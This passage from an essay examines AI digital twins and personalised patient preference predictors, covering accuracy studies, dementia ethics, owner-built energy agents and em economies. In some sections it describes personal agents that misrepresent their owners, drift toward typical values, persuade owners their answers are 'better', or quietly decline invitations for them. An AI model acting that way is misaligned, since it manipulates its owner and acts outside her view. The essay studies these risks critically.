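The most reliable way to give a twin a value is to ask the person about it directly and include the answer. People's earlier answers to a question predicted their later answers much better than a model's inferences did, and twins did best on policy questions, where the file contained clearly relevant facts. A survey for someone who wanted a faithful twin would ask fewer questions about general personality and more about the choices the twin might have to make, including which of two things she would give up to keep the other.

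This makes self-knowledge more important than it first appears. A person can answer 500 questions without having thought about her values, and the twin will still respond fluently to new ones. But it will fill the gaps with what people like her usually say, without indicating when it does so. If Marta did not yet know that her father mattered most to her, she would have no reason to add him to the file, and a reader could not tell from the twin's answers that he was missing. In a research archive, this gap makes a study less accurate, but in a medical twin it could affect her treatment.

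Marta could reduce the risk by answering some of the new questions herself before looking at the twin's replies. If two answers disagree, either the twin has filled a gap badly or her own answer does not fit the rest of her file. In the second case, the disagreement would be worth discussing with the friend who knows about the check-ups.

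## A digital twin that predicts what a patient would want

Some bioethicists want to use digital twins to predict which treatment patients would choose when they are too ill to say. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of S, a 26-year-old woman who has a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. Her doctors ask her family whether to continue it or let her die. S left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

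### How well relatives guess

Relatives in this position usually have to use *substituted judgement*, which means choosing what the patient would choose if she could. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes the usual order of authority. An *advance directive*, a document giving someone's instructions for their future care, comes first, along with any wishes the patient discussed with her doctors. If there are none, relatives infer what she would want from her values, past choices and remarks on related subjects. They use what a reasonable person would want only if they have nothing else to go on.

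Relatives often have to infer what a patient would want. Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital cannot decide for themselves when key decisions come up, and most people never write an advance directive. Even when a patient has written one, it may not cover the situation.

To test relatives, researchers describe imaginary illnesses to someone who is still competent and ask which treatments they would want, while a relative tries to predict the answers. Funer and Hempeler cite a review in which relatives were wrong in about a third of cases. That is better than tossing a coin, which would be wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question. But if 70 out of 100 patients would refuse a ventilator, a stranger who predicted "refuse" for all of them would be right more often than the average relative.

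Relatives can also be wrong when their inferences are reasonable. Marta's daughter might conclude from two years of cancelled check-ups that her mother would refuse treatment, when Marta was only afraid of what the doctor would find. Many relatives also feel guilty after deciding and doubt that they chose correctly.

### From people like the patient to the patient herself

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would ask a large sample of people about characteristics such as age, education, religion and attitudes, and about which treatments they would want in various hypothetical illnesses. A statistical model would then use the answers of people like the patient to estimate what she would want. If most young women of S's background would refuse artificial feeding, it would predict that S would refuse it too. Rid and Wendler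 considered three roles for the prediction. It could start a discussion, act as a default that relatives could overrule simply by objecting, or act as a default that they could overrule only for a compelling reason.

Many people like the idea. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 78.9% of 1,169 people said they would want such a tool used if a car accident left them unable to decide. In another study, 21 of 26 people who had made these decisions for someone else were in favour.

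Critics objected that even an accurate model of this kind would treat S as a typical member of her groups and ignore her own values and reasons. In response, Earp and colleagues, a team that includes Rid and Wendler, proposed the *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model on material by or about one patient, such as her emails, medical records, recorded conversations with doctors and answers to questions about hypothetical treatments. They could give her medical records more weight than her shopping history by training the model on them more times. The P4 would predict which treatment she would want, how much she would want her family to decide, and how strong each preference was. It might predict that S would want the feeding to continue, even if most women like her would not.

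Personal data may improve accuracy only slightly, as it did for the survey-based twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*. Those surveys were not about medical treatment, though, so a record of someone's past treatment decisions might help more.

### What the first prototypes scored

Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues published a preliminary prototype in *NEJM AI* in 2025 that used machine learning but not a fine-tuned language model. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, quote its average accuracy as "up to 70.6%", which its developers considered at least as good as typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. The lead over relatives is only a few percentage points and comes from comparing different studies. Random guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, but predicting the most common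 answer for everyone might do as well as the prototype.

Language models have reached similar figures. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted 70.5% of choices correctly. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with 5 sample questions to 64% with 10, and then levelled off. The model did better when the treatments differed more obviously.

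For a related study by the same group, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir created 50 synthetic patients from real people's choices about cancer care. Each patient answered 48 questions by choosing between two treatments that differed in survival, cost and limits on health, so guessing would be right about half the time.

We can learn little about Marta in particular from these results. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues explain that the accuracy of roughly 70% came from data in which people's preferences were much alike. They considered it still unclear whether language models could predict the choices of people whose preferences differ, which is what a P4 is meant to do.

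### Dilemmas instead of a list of values

A questionnaire that asked Marta to rank her values would record her mistaken belief that health comes first. In 2024, Earp and colleagues suggested finding values that people cannot report by having patients choose repeatedly between treatments, each better in some ways and worse in others. Patients could do this at home on a phone or in a waiting room.

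A team at the National University of Singapore is developing a system of this kind. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. The user works through a set of medical scenarios.
2. The system estimates how much she cares about living longer, comfort, independence and not being a burden to others, and how these priorities shift from one scenario to another.
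3. It applies the estimates to a new scenario and suggests a treatment.
4. It shows which values led to the suggestion, along with any tensions or inconsistencies in her priorities.
5. She can then reconsider what matters to her before making a decision.

Suppose Marta faces three dilemmas about a hypothetical illness. In each, she can be treated near home, where she would live for 12 months and see her father three evenings a week, or at a distant hospital, where she would live longer but not see him.

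| Months to live at the distant hospital | Extra months | Marta's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | Near home |
| 24 | 12 | Near home |
| 36 | 24 | Distant hospital |

She gives up 12 extra months for the evenings but not 24. If the value of an evening doesn't depend on how many she has, each weekly evening is worth between 4 and 8 extra months to her. We can use this range to predict what she would choose if a third hospital offered 18 months and one evening a week. She would gain 6 months over the treatment near home but lose two evenings, which are worth at least 8 months to her, so she should prefer to stay near home.

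Marta never had to know beforehand that her father came first, and she might find out by seeing the pattern. Real answers would be less consistent, so a statistician would look for the weights that make her choices most probable. The scenarios would also have to include her father. The four priorities that NUS Medicine lists do not obviously cover looking after somebody else, and a system limited to them might classify her choices as a wish for comfort.

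Dilemmas can also construct the preferences they are meant to reveal. Marta may invent an exchange rate between months and evenings because the task requires one, and a different set of hospitals might have led her to another. Repeating some of the dilemmas a month later would show how much of the pattern lasts.

NUS Medicine reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but not how many people took part or whether they saw the system's suggestion before giving their own answer. If they did, some may have gone along with it. P4-DT, a prototype described in an August 2026 preprint, also has patients face dilemmas instead of stating their values beforehand. It scored 81.7% in a test with 12 pairs of patients and relatives.

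Twelve pairs are enough to test whether people can use a system, but too few to show how accurate it would be for other patients. If the patients' individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for their average would run from about 72% to 91%. The lower end is hardly better than the *NEJM AI* prototype. Comparisons with relatives are just as uncertain. If a twin and a relative were equally good predictors, one would still beat the other in at least 9 of 12 pairs about 15% of the time.

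Developers must also choose what kind of program interprets the dilemmas. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney. The examples hardly improved the models' predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time, or 76% in a version that allowed for indecision. The result suggests that a person's answers to dilemmas can reveal a good deal about them that a language model misses when the answers are only in its prompt, although choosing between strangers differs from choosing one's own treatment.

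### Whether the patient's reasons matter

Before they built their prototype, Starke and Jox argued that respecting a patient means understanding and applying the reasoning behind her preferences, which requires knowing her and her story. A doctor could therefore follow a P4's correct prediction of the right treatment and still fail to respect her.

Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if nobody knows his reasons. They doubt that relatives often know a patient's reasons either, since relatives predict patients' choices badly. A P4 could also produce reasons for people to assess. For example, it might point to a 1990 email in which a patient, John, wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke.

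The first reply is convincing if the aim is to give S the treatment she would have chosen. The third is weaker because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any answer, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended opinions they had never held. John's family could check that the email exists, but not that it led to the prediction.

Starke and Jox also worried that a P4 might fall back on opinions common in the language model's original training data. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem, because developers can choose how strongly fine-tuning changes a model, but they agree that only tests can settle the question. One possible test uses a measure from *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), in which language models rated the aggressiveness of their treatment recommendations from 1 to 5. Developers could compare a twin's ratings with those of the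 same model before it received any of the patient's data. If the ratings hardly differed between patients with opposite values, the twin would be useless, even if its answers sounded personal.

The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether a P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. He favours the second, and Earp and colleagues agree. They would not withhold intravenous drugs from a patient just because a terror of needles had always stopped her from consenting. On this view, Marta's P4 should not take her cancelled check-ups to mean that she wants to avoid treatment.

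This makes the predictor harder to test and gives its designers more power. If Marta refused an imaginary operation out of fear and her twin predicted that she would accept it, a standard accuracy test would count that prediction as an error, even though it is what Earp and colleagues want. Somebody also has to decide which of her reactions are fears and which are values. A fear of needles is easy to classify, but a patient who dreads depending on other people may be irrationally afraid, or may value independence above a longer life.

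### Social media and predictions nobody can check

Several critics object to training a P4 on social media, where people present themselves for an audience. Earp and colleagues reply that developers could use interviews, questionnaires and medical records instead, and should respect a patient's wish to exclude her posts. They also cite evidence that people who feel able to express their "true self" on Facebook post more often and reveal more, so software might be able to identify whose posts are sincere. They note that people also try to make a good impression when they discuss future care, for instance by exaggerating their religious or family values.

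The last point is fair, but a conversation about future care is at least about the decision at hand. A patient's post about a divorce, however sincere, may be no guide to whether they would want a ventilator.

Even with better data, nobody can ask S whether a prediction was right, and if she dies, she can never confirm it. A patient who recovers might answer differently than she would have before, because the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues accept this, but point out that relatives' guesses have the same problem. They propose testing predictors on people who can still make their own decisions, as researchers already do with relatives' guesses. Where possible, researchers could also compare predictions with what patients said shortly before they lost the capacity to decide.

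These tests would show which method best predicts answers to hypothetical questions, but not whether a healthy person's answer is a good guide to what she would want when ill. Two of the critics, Jonathan Herington and Benzi Kluger, argue that patients often predict their own future preferences badly. Comparing a P4 with relatives is still better than having no test, because either the P4 or the relatives will influence the decision anyway.

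According to Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, if a predictor were accurate, families and doctors might have a moral or even a legal duty to follow it, and so could no longer choose what they thought best for the patient. Earp and colleagues want the predictor to be optional and people to make the final decision. But once S's husband and parents have seen a prediction, they can't argue as if it did not exist, and whichever side it favours will cite it.

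### Unnecessary or unhelpful

A month after the April reply, Marchegiani (2026) objected in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a P4 has no useful role, no matter what information the patient has left behind. If her messages and records show what she would want, her family should read them directly. If they do not, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population. If she watches horror films and orders Chinese food, for example, the model might take that as evidence that she would refuse life support. Even if that guess were right, it would not reflect her own values, which is the fault the P4 was supposed to correct. Her family could also easily mistake the guess for a personal one, because the model had trained on her data.

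Fine-tuning also discards the date, listener and tone of a patient's remarks, which can show whether she was serious or joking when she said she never wanted to live on a machine. Marchegiani proposes a *patient preference retriever* that would search her records and present her own words, with their date and source, as evidence for or against a treatment, and her family would decide what they meant.

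Earp and colleagues partly anticipated this objection when they argued that a P4 could infer a person's underlying preferences from many pieces of data and apply them to a situation she never discussed. Marta's dilemmas support their argument. None of her three choices mentions the third hospital, so even if a retriever found all three, her daughter would still have to work out how Marta weighs one thing against another. Her family could not simply have read the prediction in those choices, but it is still based entirely on them and is not a guess about people like her.

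The objection is much stronger against a P4 trained on someone's emails and browsing history, which contain few comparable choices. S presumably left messages but no answers to dilemmas, so a retriever would be safer. It would also be obvious when a retriever had found nothing relevant, whereas a language model would still produce an answer.

### Correcting a draft directive

Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested using a P4 earlier, while the patient can still disagree with it. The model would draft an advance directive, and the patient would correct or approve it, with her family's help if she wished. Other commentators have proposed a similar "P4-assisted living will".

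Her approval would change the document's standing. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that a directive is more than evidence of what a patient would choose. By making one, she exercises her right to decide, which even an accurate prediction cannot do for her. Funer and Hempeler therefore want at least as much effort to go into helping people write directives as into predicting the wishes of people who haven't written one.

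Advance directives have a disappointing record, however. Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that planning care in advance influences end-of-life treatment decisions or makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals. Few people do such planning, even after decades of campaigns. A draft that took ten minutes to correct might persuade more people to do it, but would not by itself ensure that a doctor finds the document when it is needed and interprets it correctly.

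People may also approve drafts that are wrong. In the Swedish choice-blindness experiments, participants left about half of the reversed answers uncorrected, and a fluent draft in Marta's style could be even easier to accept. As with any twin, she should answer the most important questions herself before reading the draft. She could then talk to her doctor about any answers that differ.

### Whether earlier values bind a changed patient

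A patient who can no longer make her own decisions may still have likes and dislikes, and these may conflict with what she used to value. This problem came up with the Dutch patient who had the brain stimulator, and it is far more common in dementia.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease, in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Andrew Firlik, a medical student who visited her, described her as one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed peanut-butter sandwiches and painted much the same picture again and again. Dworkin supposes that, while competent, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He asks whether doctors should let her die if she now gets pneumonia.

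Dworkin thought they should follow the document, for two reasons. The first is autonomy. In his view, we respect people's choices so that they can shape their lives by their own values, not because they always know what is good for them. Margo can no longer do this, so her last competent decision stands. He called this *precedent autonomy*.

His second reason concerns her interests. The sandwiches serve her *experiential interests*, his term for interests in having enjoyable experiences. People also have *critical interests* in the things that make their lives good by their own standards, such as raising children well or not ending their lives in complete dependence. Margo has forgotten her critical interests, but Dworkin thought her life could still go better or worse depending on whether they were met.

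Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubted that most people want their lives to form a coherent story, since many take life a day at a time. People who sign directives may also know little about dementia and expect it to be worse than it is, and nobody has to inform them first, as a doctor must before an operation. Above all, she objected to letting a contented woman die for the sake of concerns the woman no longer has. In earlier work, she had used Parfit's ideas to ask whether someone with severe dementia is the same person who signed the directive.

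They disagree mainly about whether a value can still give others a reason to act once its owner has stopped holding it. In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between them, arguing that many people with Alzheimer's can no longer plan a life but still value things, meaning that they think those things are worth caring about and not merely pleasant. If she is right, carers have to find out what such a patient values now before they consult any record of what the patient valued earlier.

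Suppose Marta trains a twin at fifty-four, and her choices give little weight to years when she could not see her father. At seventy-eight she has dementia, her father is long dead, and she enjoys the radio and her lunch. She gets pneumonia, and the twin predicts that she would refuse antibiotics.

Dworkin's argument from autonomy gives this prediction no authority, because Marta never decided to refuse antibiotics. It would apply if she had signed a document telling doctors to follow her twin, but they would then have to use the version she had approved, not one the developer had since updated. His argument from critical interests lets the twin count only as evidence of what used to make her life good by her own standards. That evidence is out of date because it cannot show whether she found other reasons to live after her father died.

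Dresser's objections apply to a twin at least as strongly as to a directive. A signed form is visibly old, but the twin would answer in the present tense and in Marta's manner, and might seem more like the real Marta than the woman now living with dementia. The twin's one advantage is that her daughter could describe Marta's current situation to it, including her contentment, and see whether the prediction changed. But none of Marta's data would come from a contented life with dementia, so the answer would probably come mostly from the language model's general training.

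Earp and colleagues say that doctors should ask about an incapacitated patient's current attitudes, both as clues to her earlier preferences and because they may deserve weight in themselves. Marta's current attitudes should count for more than the prediction, and she should get the antibiotics. If she had discussed dementia with a doctor and then written a directive about it, that directive would be much harder to set aside.

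Dresser's main objection hardly applies to S if her diagnosis is right, because she then has no present experiences or wishes that could conflict with her earlier values. A prediction based on S's own choices could reasonably influence the decision about feeding her, provided she had faced suitable dilemmas before she collapsed, which few people have done by twenty-six.

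## Personal AI agents that act for a living owner

The owner of a personal AI agent can correct it whenever she likes, whereas a patient in a coma can't object to what her digital twin predicts. This ought to make the agent safer, but it will also have years in which to influence its owner while she is still making up her mind.

### Twelve people who helped to build their own agents

Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, looked at how well owners can judge an agent that they helped to make. Twelve people in the UK each got an agent that answered questions about household energy on their behalf. The study ran as follows:

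1. Participants filled in a survey about their values, personality, attitudes and home.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5 turned each person's answers into a short description, which told the agent whom to represent.
3. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description and added to it.
4. They responded to three invented energy scenarios and then read their agent's responses. If the two differed a lot, software rewrote the description using what the participant had said, and the agent tried again.
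5. Later, participants and agents responded separately to five new scenarios, and participants rated their agents.

Ten participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. They had not seen how their agents did on the new scenarios, where some agents took the same side as their owner every time and others almost never did. Agents gave "strong" answers more often than people did and always picked a side, even though people sometimes chose neither. When a scenario asked for a number, people's answers varied widely while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale.

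The agents' errors also tended to go in the same direction. One scenario proposed charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its owner disagreed, the agent supported the proposal and the owner opposed it. Owners worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents' explanations focused on the benefits to the grid. No owner could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only one agent.

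Fell suggests several reasons why people trusted their agents so much. The interviews mostly ended after the software had fixed any bad answers, so participants last saw their agents doing well. People also tend to accept general statements as personal ones (the "Barnum effect") and to like things they helped to make (the "IKEA effect"). Some may have liked how the agent made them look. One participant wanted a discounted tariff for poorer households to depend on the time of day, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. The agent instead answered that some households would find it hard to change their habits. The participant said it had cleverly captured "everything that I would want".

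Fell calls this combination an "overtrust engine". The study shows that participants trusted their agents more than the agents' performance justified, but it can't show that helping to design the agents caused this, because there was no comparison group that got agents without helping to design them. Few people have firm opinions about energy tariffs, so some mismatches may only mean that owners would answer differently on another day. That would not explain why the errors about car charging all went in the same direction.

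### Twins that meet strangers for their owners

Some matchmaking platforms already let users' digital twins talk to each other to estimate whether the users would get on. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, using recorded video calls between strangers who had afterwards rated how much they liked each other on a scale from 1 to 7. They made twins of 710 people (355 pairs) from only each person's questionnaire answers and other calls. The twins in each pair held four simulated conversations, and then the language model rated the partner on each owner's behalf. The table shows how well different sources of information predicted each pair's average liking.

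| Source of the prediction | Correlation with real liking |
|---|---|
| Both people's questionnaires | 0.242 |
| The twins' conversation | 0.277 |
| The real conversation, rated by the same model | 0.321 |
| Questionnaires and both people's past ratings | 0.330 |

The twins' conversation was nearly as informative as the real one. It also carried some information that the questionnaires and past ratings lacked. When the researchers substituted another pair's simulated conversation, the correlation disappeared.

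The twins were much worse at standing in for one particular person. In 223 pairs where one person had liked the other more, the twins identified which one only 53–54% of the time, barely better than chance. Training the twins to sound more like their owners did not help, and in a second, exploratory round it made the predictions worse. Giving a twin its owner's average rating of other people brought its scores closer to the human range, but the twin then relied too heavily on that number. When the researchers gave it somebody else's average instead, the correlation with its owner's ratings fell from 0.284 to 0.005.

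Ye and colleagues had more success with a small statistical model that learned from other real calls how to combine a twin's answers with its owner's past ratings. It predicted how much a pair liked each other better than the past ratings and questionnaires did. But it identified which person liked the other more in about 61% of pairs, with or without the twin's answers. The researchers conclude that people should treat a twin's recommendation as a hint and check it by meeting.

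Liking someone after one call is not a value, and most participants gave high ratings, which left little variation for any method to predict. Even so, a twin that can hold a conversation for its owner may be poor at predicting what she would think of the other person. This matters to anyone who lets an agent choose whom they meet, because friends and partners influence what people come to care about.

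### How an agent could change what its owner values

An agent can misrepresent its owner without changing her, but it could also change her by keeping her to the values she held when she set it up. Suppose Marta's agent learns to keep her evenings free for her father. After he dies, it keeps declining invitations, including one from a choir she would have loved. Because she never hears about the choir, she misses a chance to come to value singing.

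Something similar happened on a small scale in Fell's study. One participant opposed the discounted tariff for poorer households during the interview, and the software added this to the agent's description. The agent later opposed another proposal that involved such a tariff, but the participant was neutral about it.

Continual updating helps less than one might expect. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AI YOU Town*, describe a twin whose profile changes as its owner talks. For traits measured as numbers, the system combines its previous estimate $\mu_{t-1}$ with a new observation $x_t$:

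$$\mu_t = \frac{\mu_{t-1}/\sigma_{t-1}^2 + x_t/\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2}{1/\sigma_{t-1}^2 + 1/\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ measures uncertainty, so the less certain figure gets less weight. The estimate becomes more certain with every observation, so each new observation changes it less. Suppose 100 observations put Marta's interest in music at 0.2 out of 1. She then joins the choir, and every later observation is 0.8. If all the observations are equally reliable, the estimate needs another 100 to reach 0.5. The formula works well for a trait that stays the same while evidence accumulates, but when a person changes, it treats the new observations as noisy measurements of the old trait.

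An agent could also replace unusual values with typical ones. One of Fell's participants said she would rather be cold and have beautiful windows. An agent that did not know this might well accept a grant for modern double glazing. In the interviews, every agent's first answer supported the discounted tariff, though not every participant did. The agents ruled it out only after their descriptions explicitly said that the owner preferred other kinds of help. Agents matched their owners best where people mostly agreed, and so where the personal description mattered least. The survey-based twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* had the same weakness.

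One unwanted set of windows would not change what the woman loves. Fell worries that if very many agents err in the same direction, companies and researchers would see less variety in what people want. She might eventually find that nobody repairs old windows any more. This is speculative, and twelve people are too few to show how likely it is.

The agent's suggestions might also change its owner's views. Four of Fell's participants described their agent's answer as "better" than their own, and some changed their minds. Fell points out that an agent and its owner can come to agree because the agent adapts to the owner, the owner adapts to the agent, or both. If Marta's agent tells her that someone who puts health first would hate a long drive to work, and she agrees, her satisfaction doesn't show which of them adapted.

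Fell cites studies of how chatbots persuade people about politics as a sign that views are easy to shape. Unlike those chatbots, a personal agent presents its suggestion as the owner's own opinion. This is closer to the Swedish choice-blindness experiments, where part of the shift in opinion lasted a week. Fell did not test whether participants' new views lasted, and a view about tariffs is very different from a value, so the evidence that personal agents could change their owners' values this way is weak.

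Finally, an owner might lose practice at judging for herself. If an agent chooses Marta's charities, answers her invitations and words her condolences for ten years, she may have little experience of weighing such things when she has to decide about her father's care. Fell's participants all wanted an agent that would at first only advise and would act only with permission. Some expected to give it more freedom once they trusted it, and part of the appeal was avoiding the bother of energy decisions. Owners could therefore lose practice, but the claim that this would weaken their judgement rests more on argument than experiment. An owner who no longer has to compare tariffs might equally spend the time thinking about her father's care.

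### Letting software compose a life story

The writer Nicholas Carr argues that people who outsource memory to a machine also outsource part of their intellect and identity. Turner and Schneider consider what this would mean for narrative theories of the self, according to which people unify their lives by turning them into a story.

A *lifelog* is a record of someone's experiences from their own point of view. A small camera worn around the neck takes pictures throughout the day, which are then edited into a sequence with some narrative structure. Someone who relies on this may have less reason to work out for herself how the parts of her life fit together. If having a self requires actively interpreting one's own life, as narrative theories seem to imply, handing over the interpretation could weaken the self.

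The story also expresses values, because someone has to decide which events matter. A program that favoured bright pictures with several smiling faces would fill Marta's story with holidays and leave out most of the evenings with her father.

Turner and Schneider also give the opposing argument. Perhaps narrative theories require only that a person can explain how the events of her life are connected, no matter who first came up with the explanation. On this view, a device could strengthen the self, for example by helping someone with Alzheimer's disease recover a life story she would otherwise lose. If the device counts as part of her mind, it arguably also makes her more autonomous.

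The reply works well for the patient, who would have less of a story without help, but it is less convincing for Marta, who could compose her own. Much would depend on whether she argued with the program's version and changed it or only scrolled through it.

### Danaher and Nyholm on digital duplicates

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm ask when anyone should create a *digital duplicate*, their term for a partial recreation of a real person that can act with some independence. Danaher and Nyholm (2024), in *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates*, propose a "minimally viable permissibility principle" with five conditions:

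1. The person gives informed consent to the duplicate's creation and continued use.
2. The duplicate does at least some good.
3. Other people know when they are dealing with a duplicate.
4. Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
5. The situation does not call for the real person to be present.

Danaher thinks the risks are significant and hard to reduce adequately. Tech Policy Press's *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* calls for enforceable legal rights to back the conditions.

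Consent raises problems here besides privacy. Fell's participants were mostly happy for others to use their agents, but their confidence was based on tests that the agents had been given help to pass. Consent may also become less meaningful over time. If an agent has gradually changed what Marta wants, her willingness to keep it is partly a result of that change.

The fifth condition matters most for her father. An agent could phone him every evening in Marta's voice, tell him that it is an agent, and perhaps cheer him up, but it could not keep him company at dinner the way she does.

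In *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity*, Nyholm (2024) returns to a related question he raised with Danaher, about people as unique individuals and scarce resources. Each of us can be in only one place at a time. Digital duplicates could relieve this scarcity and so increase the good that one person does for others. For instance, a professor's duplicate could tutor students all night. But many philosophers think that scarcity adds to the value of a life. If they are right, making people less scarce might also make them less valuable.

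The worry seems stronger for people's actions than for their worth. Marta would matter just as much if a thousand duplicates of her existed. But her visits mean something to her father partly because she gives up an evening that she can't use for anything else. He learns much less about what she cares about from a call that takes her no time or effort.

### Choices with no best option

An agent might know its owner's values perfectly and still be unable to make some of her choices. In *Human in the Loop!*, Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better overall and they are not equally good. Her examples include choosing between becoming a physician or an architect, and between living in the city or the country. One way to recognise such a choice is to improve one option slightly. If two careers were exactly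 equal, an extra £100 a year in one would settle the matter, but often it doesn't.

Chang distinguishes these hard choices from cases where someone lacks information or where the options can't be compared at all. She thinks something about the options themselves rules out tossing a coin in a hard choice, but not in those other cases. A person can instead *commit* to one of the options. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives her example of a woman who could spend her life with Tom, Dick or Harry. If the woman commits to Harry, she makes him the best partner for her, but if she *drifts* into a relationship with him without committing, he remains on a par with the other two.

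If Chang is right, the woman could not have found the answer by knowing herself better, because her commitment creates part of it. Even if an agent correctly predicted that commitment, she would still have to make it herself. Someone could object that such choices feel open only because we don't know how each life would turn out, and that an agent with better forecasts would find the best option. Chang replies that parity is distinct from uncertainty, so in some cases more information would not help.

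Most agents would not detect a hard choice. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify options that have no common measure. Marta's job offers show how this can happen. She gives money a weight of 1 and time with her father a weight of 3. A new job scores +3 for money and −1 for time with him, so its weighted total is 0, the same as staying where she is. A program that adds up the scores treats the two jobs as tied, so it would accept the new one if the employer added a free lunch worth 0.01. If the options were really on a par, such a small improvement should not decide between them.

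In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang said that forcing a ranking on such options distorts value, and that AI should learn to recognise hard choices and present them to people. A program could roughly approximate this by giving Marta's father a range of weights, say from 2 to 4. The job's total would then run from +1 to −1, and the program could refer the decision to her because the answer depends on the exact weight. Strictly, the range represents uncertainty about the weight, not parity, but it would flag the same choice.

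Referring decisions to the owner has a drawback, since many people want an agent so that they can stop making decisions. Wang adds that keeping a human involved is not enough in many settings. An agent could still do a lot without asking its owner. It could book the cheaper of two otherwise identical trains, gather facts about a care home, and rule out any option that is worse in every way that matters to its owner. It could probably also pick between two soups that are on a par, because Chang accepts that outside considerations, such as saving time, can justify an arbitrary choice.

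Marta, rather than her agent, should make the choices that will shape what she cares about afterwards, such as whether her father moves in with her. Some of these choices look trivial at the time. For example, an agent might treat an invitation to join a choir as a minor scheduling matter.

### What owners can learn from an agent

Agents may also help people find out what they value. One of Fell's participants opposed automated control of household appliances. After reading his agent's answer, he realised that he objected only to control by a third party and would be happy to run his own smart controls. Others learned by disagreeing with their agents, whose answers implied that anyone who valued fairness would support the discounted tariff. Participants who did not support it had to explain why. Reading the agent's description had a similar effect. One man, described there as environmentally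 responsible, said that whether he really was "is another matter".

An agent with access to Marta's calendar could show her the check-ups she has cancelled alongside her visits to her father, which she hardly ever cancels. Danaher and Nyholm mention another possible benefit, a duplicate that represents a more rational version of someone who is tired or drunk. It might hold an angry message until the morning.

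It can be hard to tell whether an owner has learned something or just given in. The man with the appliances still wanted control over his own home, but he stated that concern more precisely. The participant who had complained about television replaced a stated reason with one that sounded kinder. The man's change looks more like self-knowledge, but both people were pleased with their agents, so asking about satisfaction would not distinguish the two cases. Asking them the original question again some weeks later would be a better test.

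Fell suggests describing the agent as a well-informed adviser instead of a copy of its owner, which might make people more critical, and letting it act only in areas where tests have shown a good match. Marta would then see the pattern in her calendar before the agent offered an explanation. She might conclude that she cares more about her father than about her health, or that she is frightened of clinics. The calendar fits both explanations, but if the agent confidently stated the first, she could easily accept it without considering the second.

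## Emulated brains in a competitive economy

A personal agent can misrepresent its owner because it has only her answers and habits to work from. An emulation made from a perfect scan of her brain would start with all of her values, including any she had never noticed. Even so, some writers expect a society of emulated people to hold values quite unlike ours, because of what would happen after the copying.

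No one can test this yet, because as of 2026 nobody has convincingly emulated even a fly's brain. In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Caspar Oesterheld thinks emulation will probably become possible eventually, but that AI built from scratch may well come first and prevent an age of emulations. AI has since advanced much faster than emulation, so the economy he discusses may never exist.

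### Hanson's scenario

The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), calls emulated people "ems" and uses economics and other social sciences to work out how they would live. He argues that we can apply theory to the future even though we have no documents or buildings from it to study. He had sketched the idea in a 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, which assumes that nobody has built human-level AI. People's ability to work would then still be the main form of wealth, and most people would spend much of their time working.

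Ems' wages would be low because ems are cheap to copy. Suppose it costs £10 a day to run an em whose work sells for £15. Anyone with a spare computer can make money by running another copy, and competition between the copies lowers the price of a day's work to barely more than £10. To calm readers, Hanson points out that almost all humans lived on near-subsistence wages until a few hundred years ago, but a reviewer on Econlib (2016) complained that such attempts consistently backfire.

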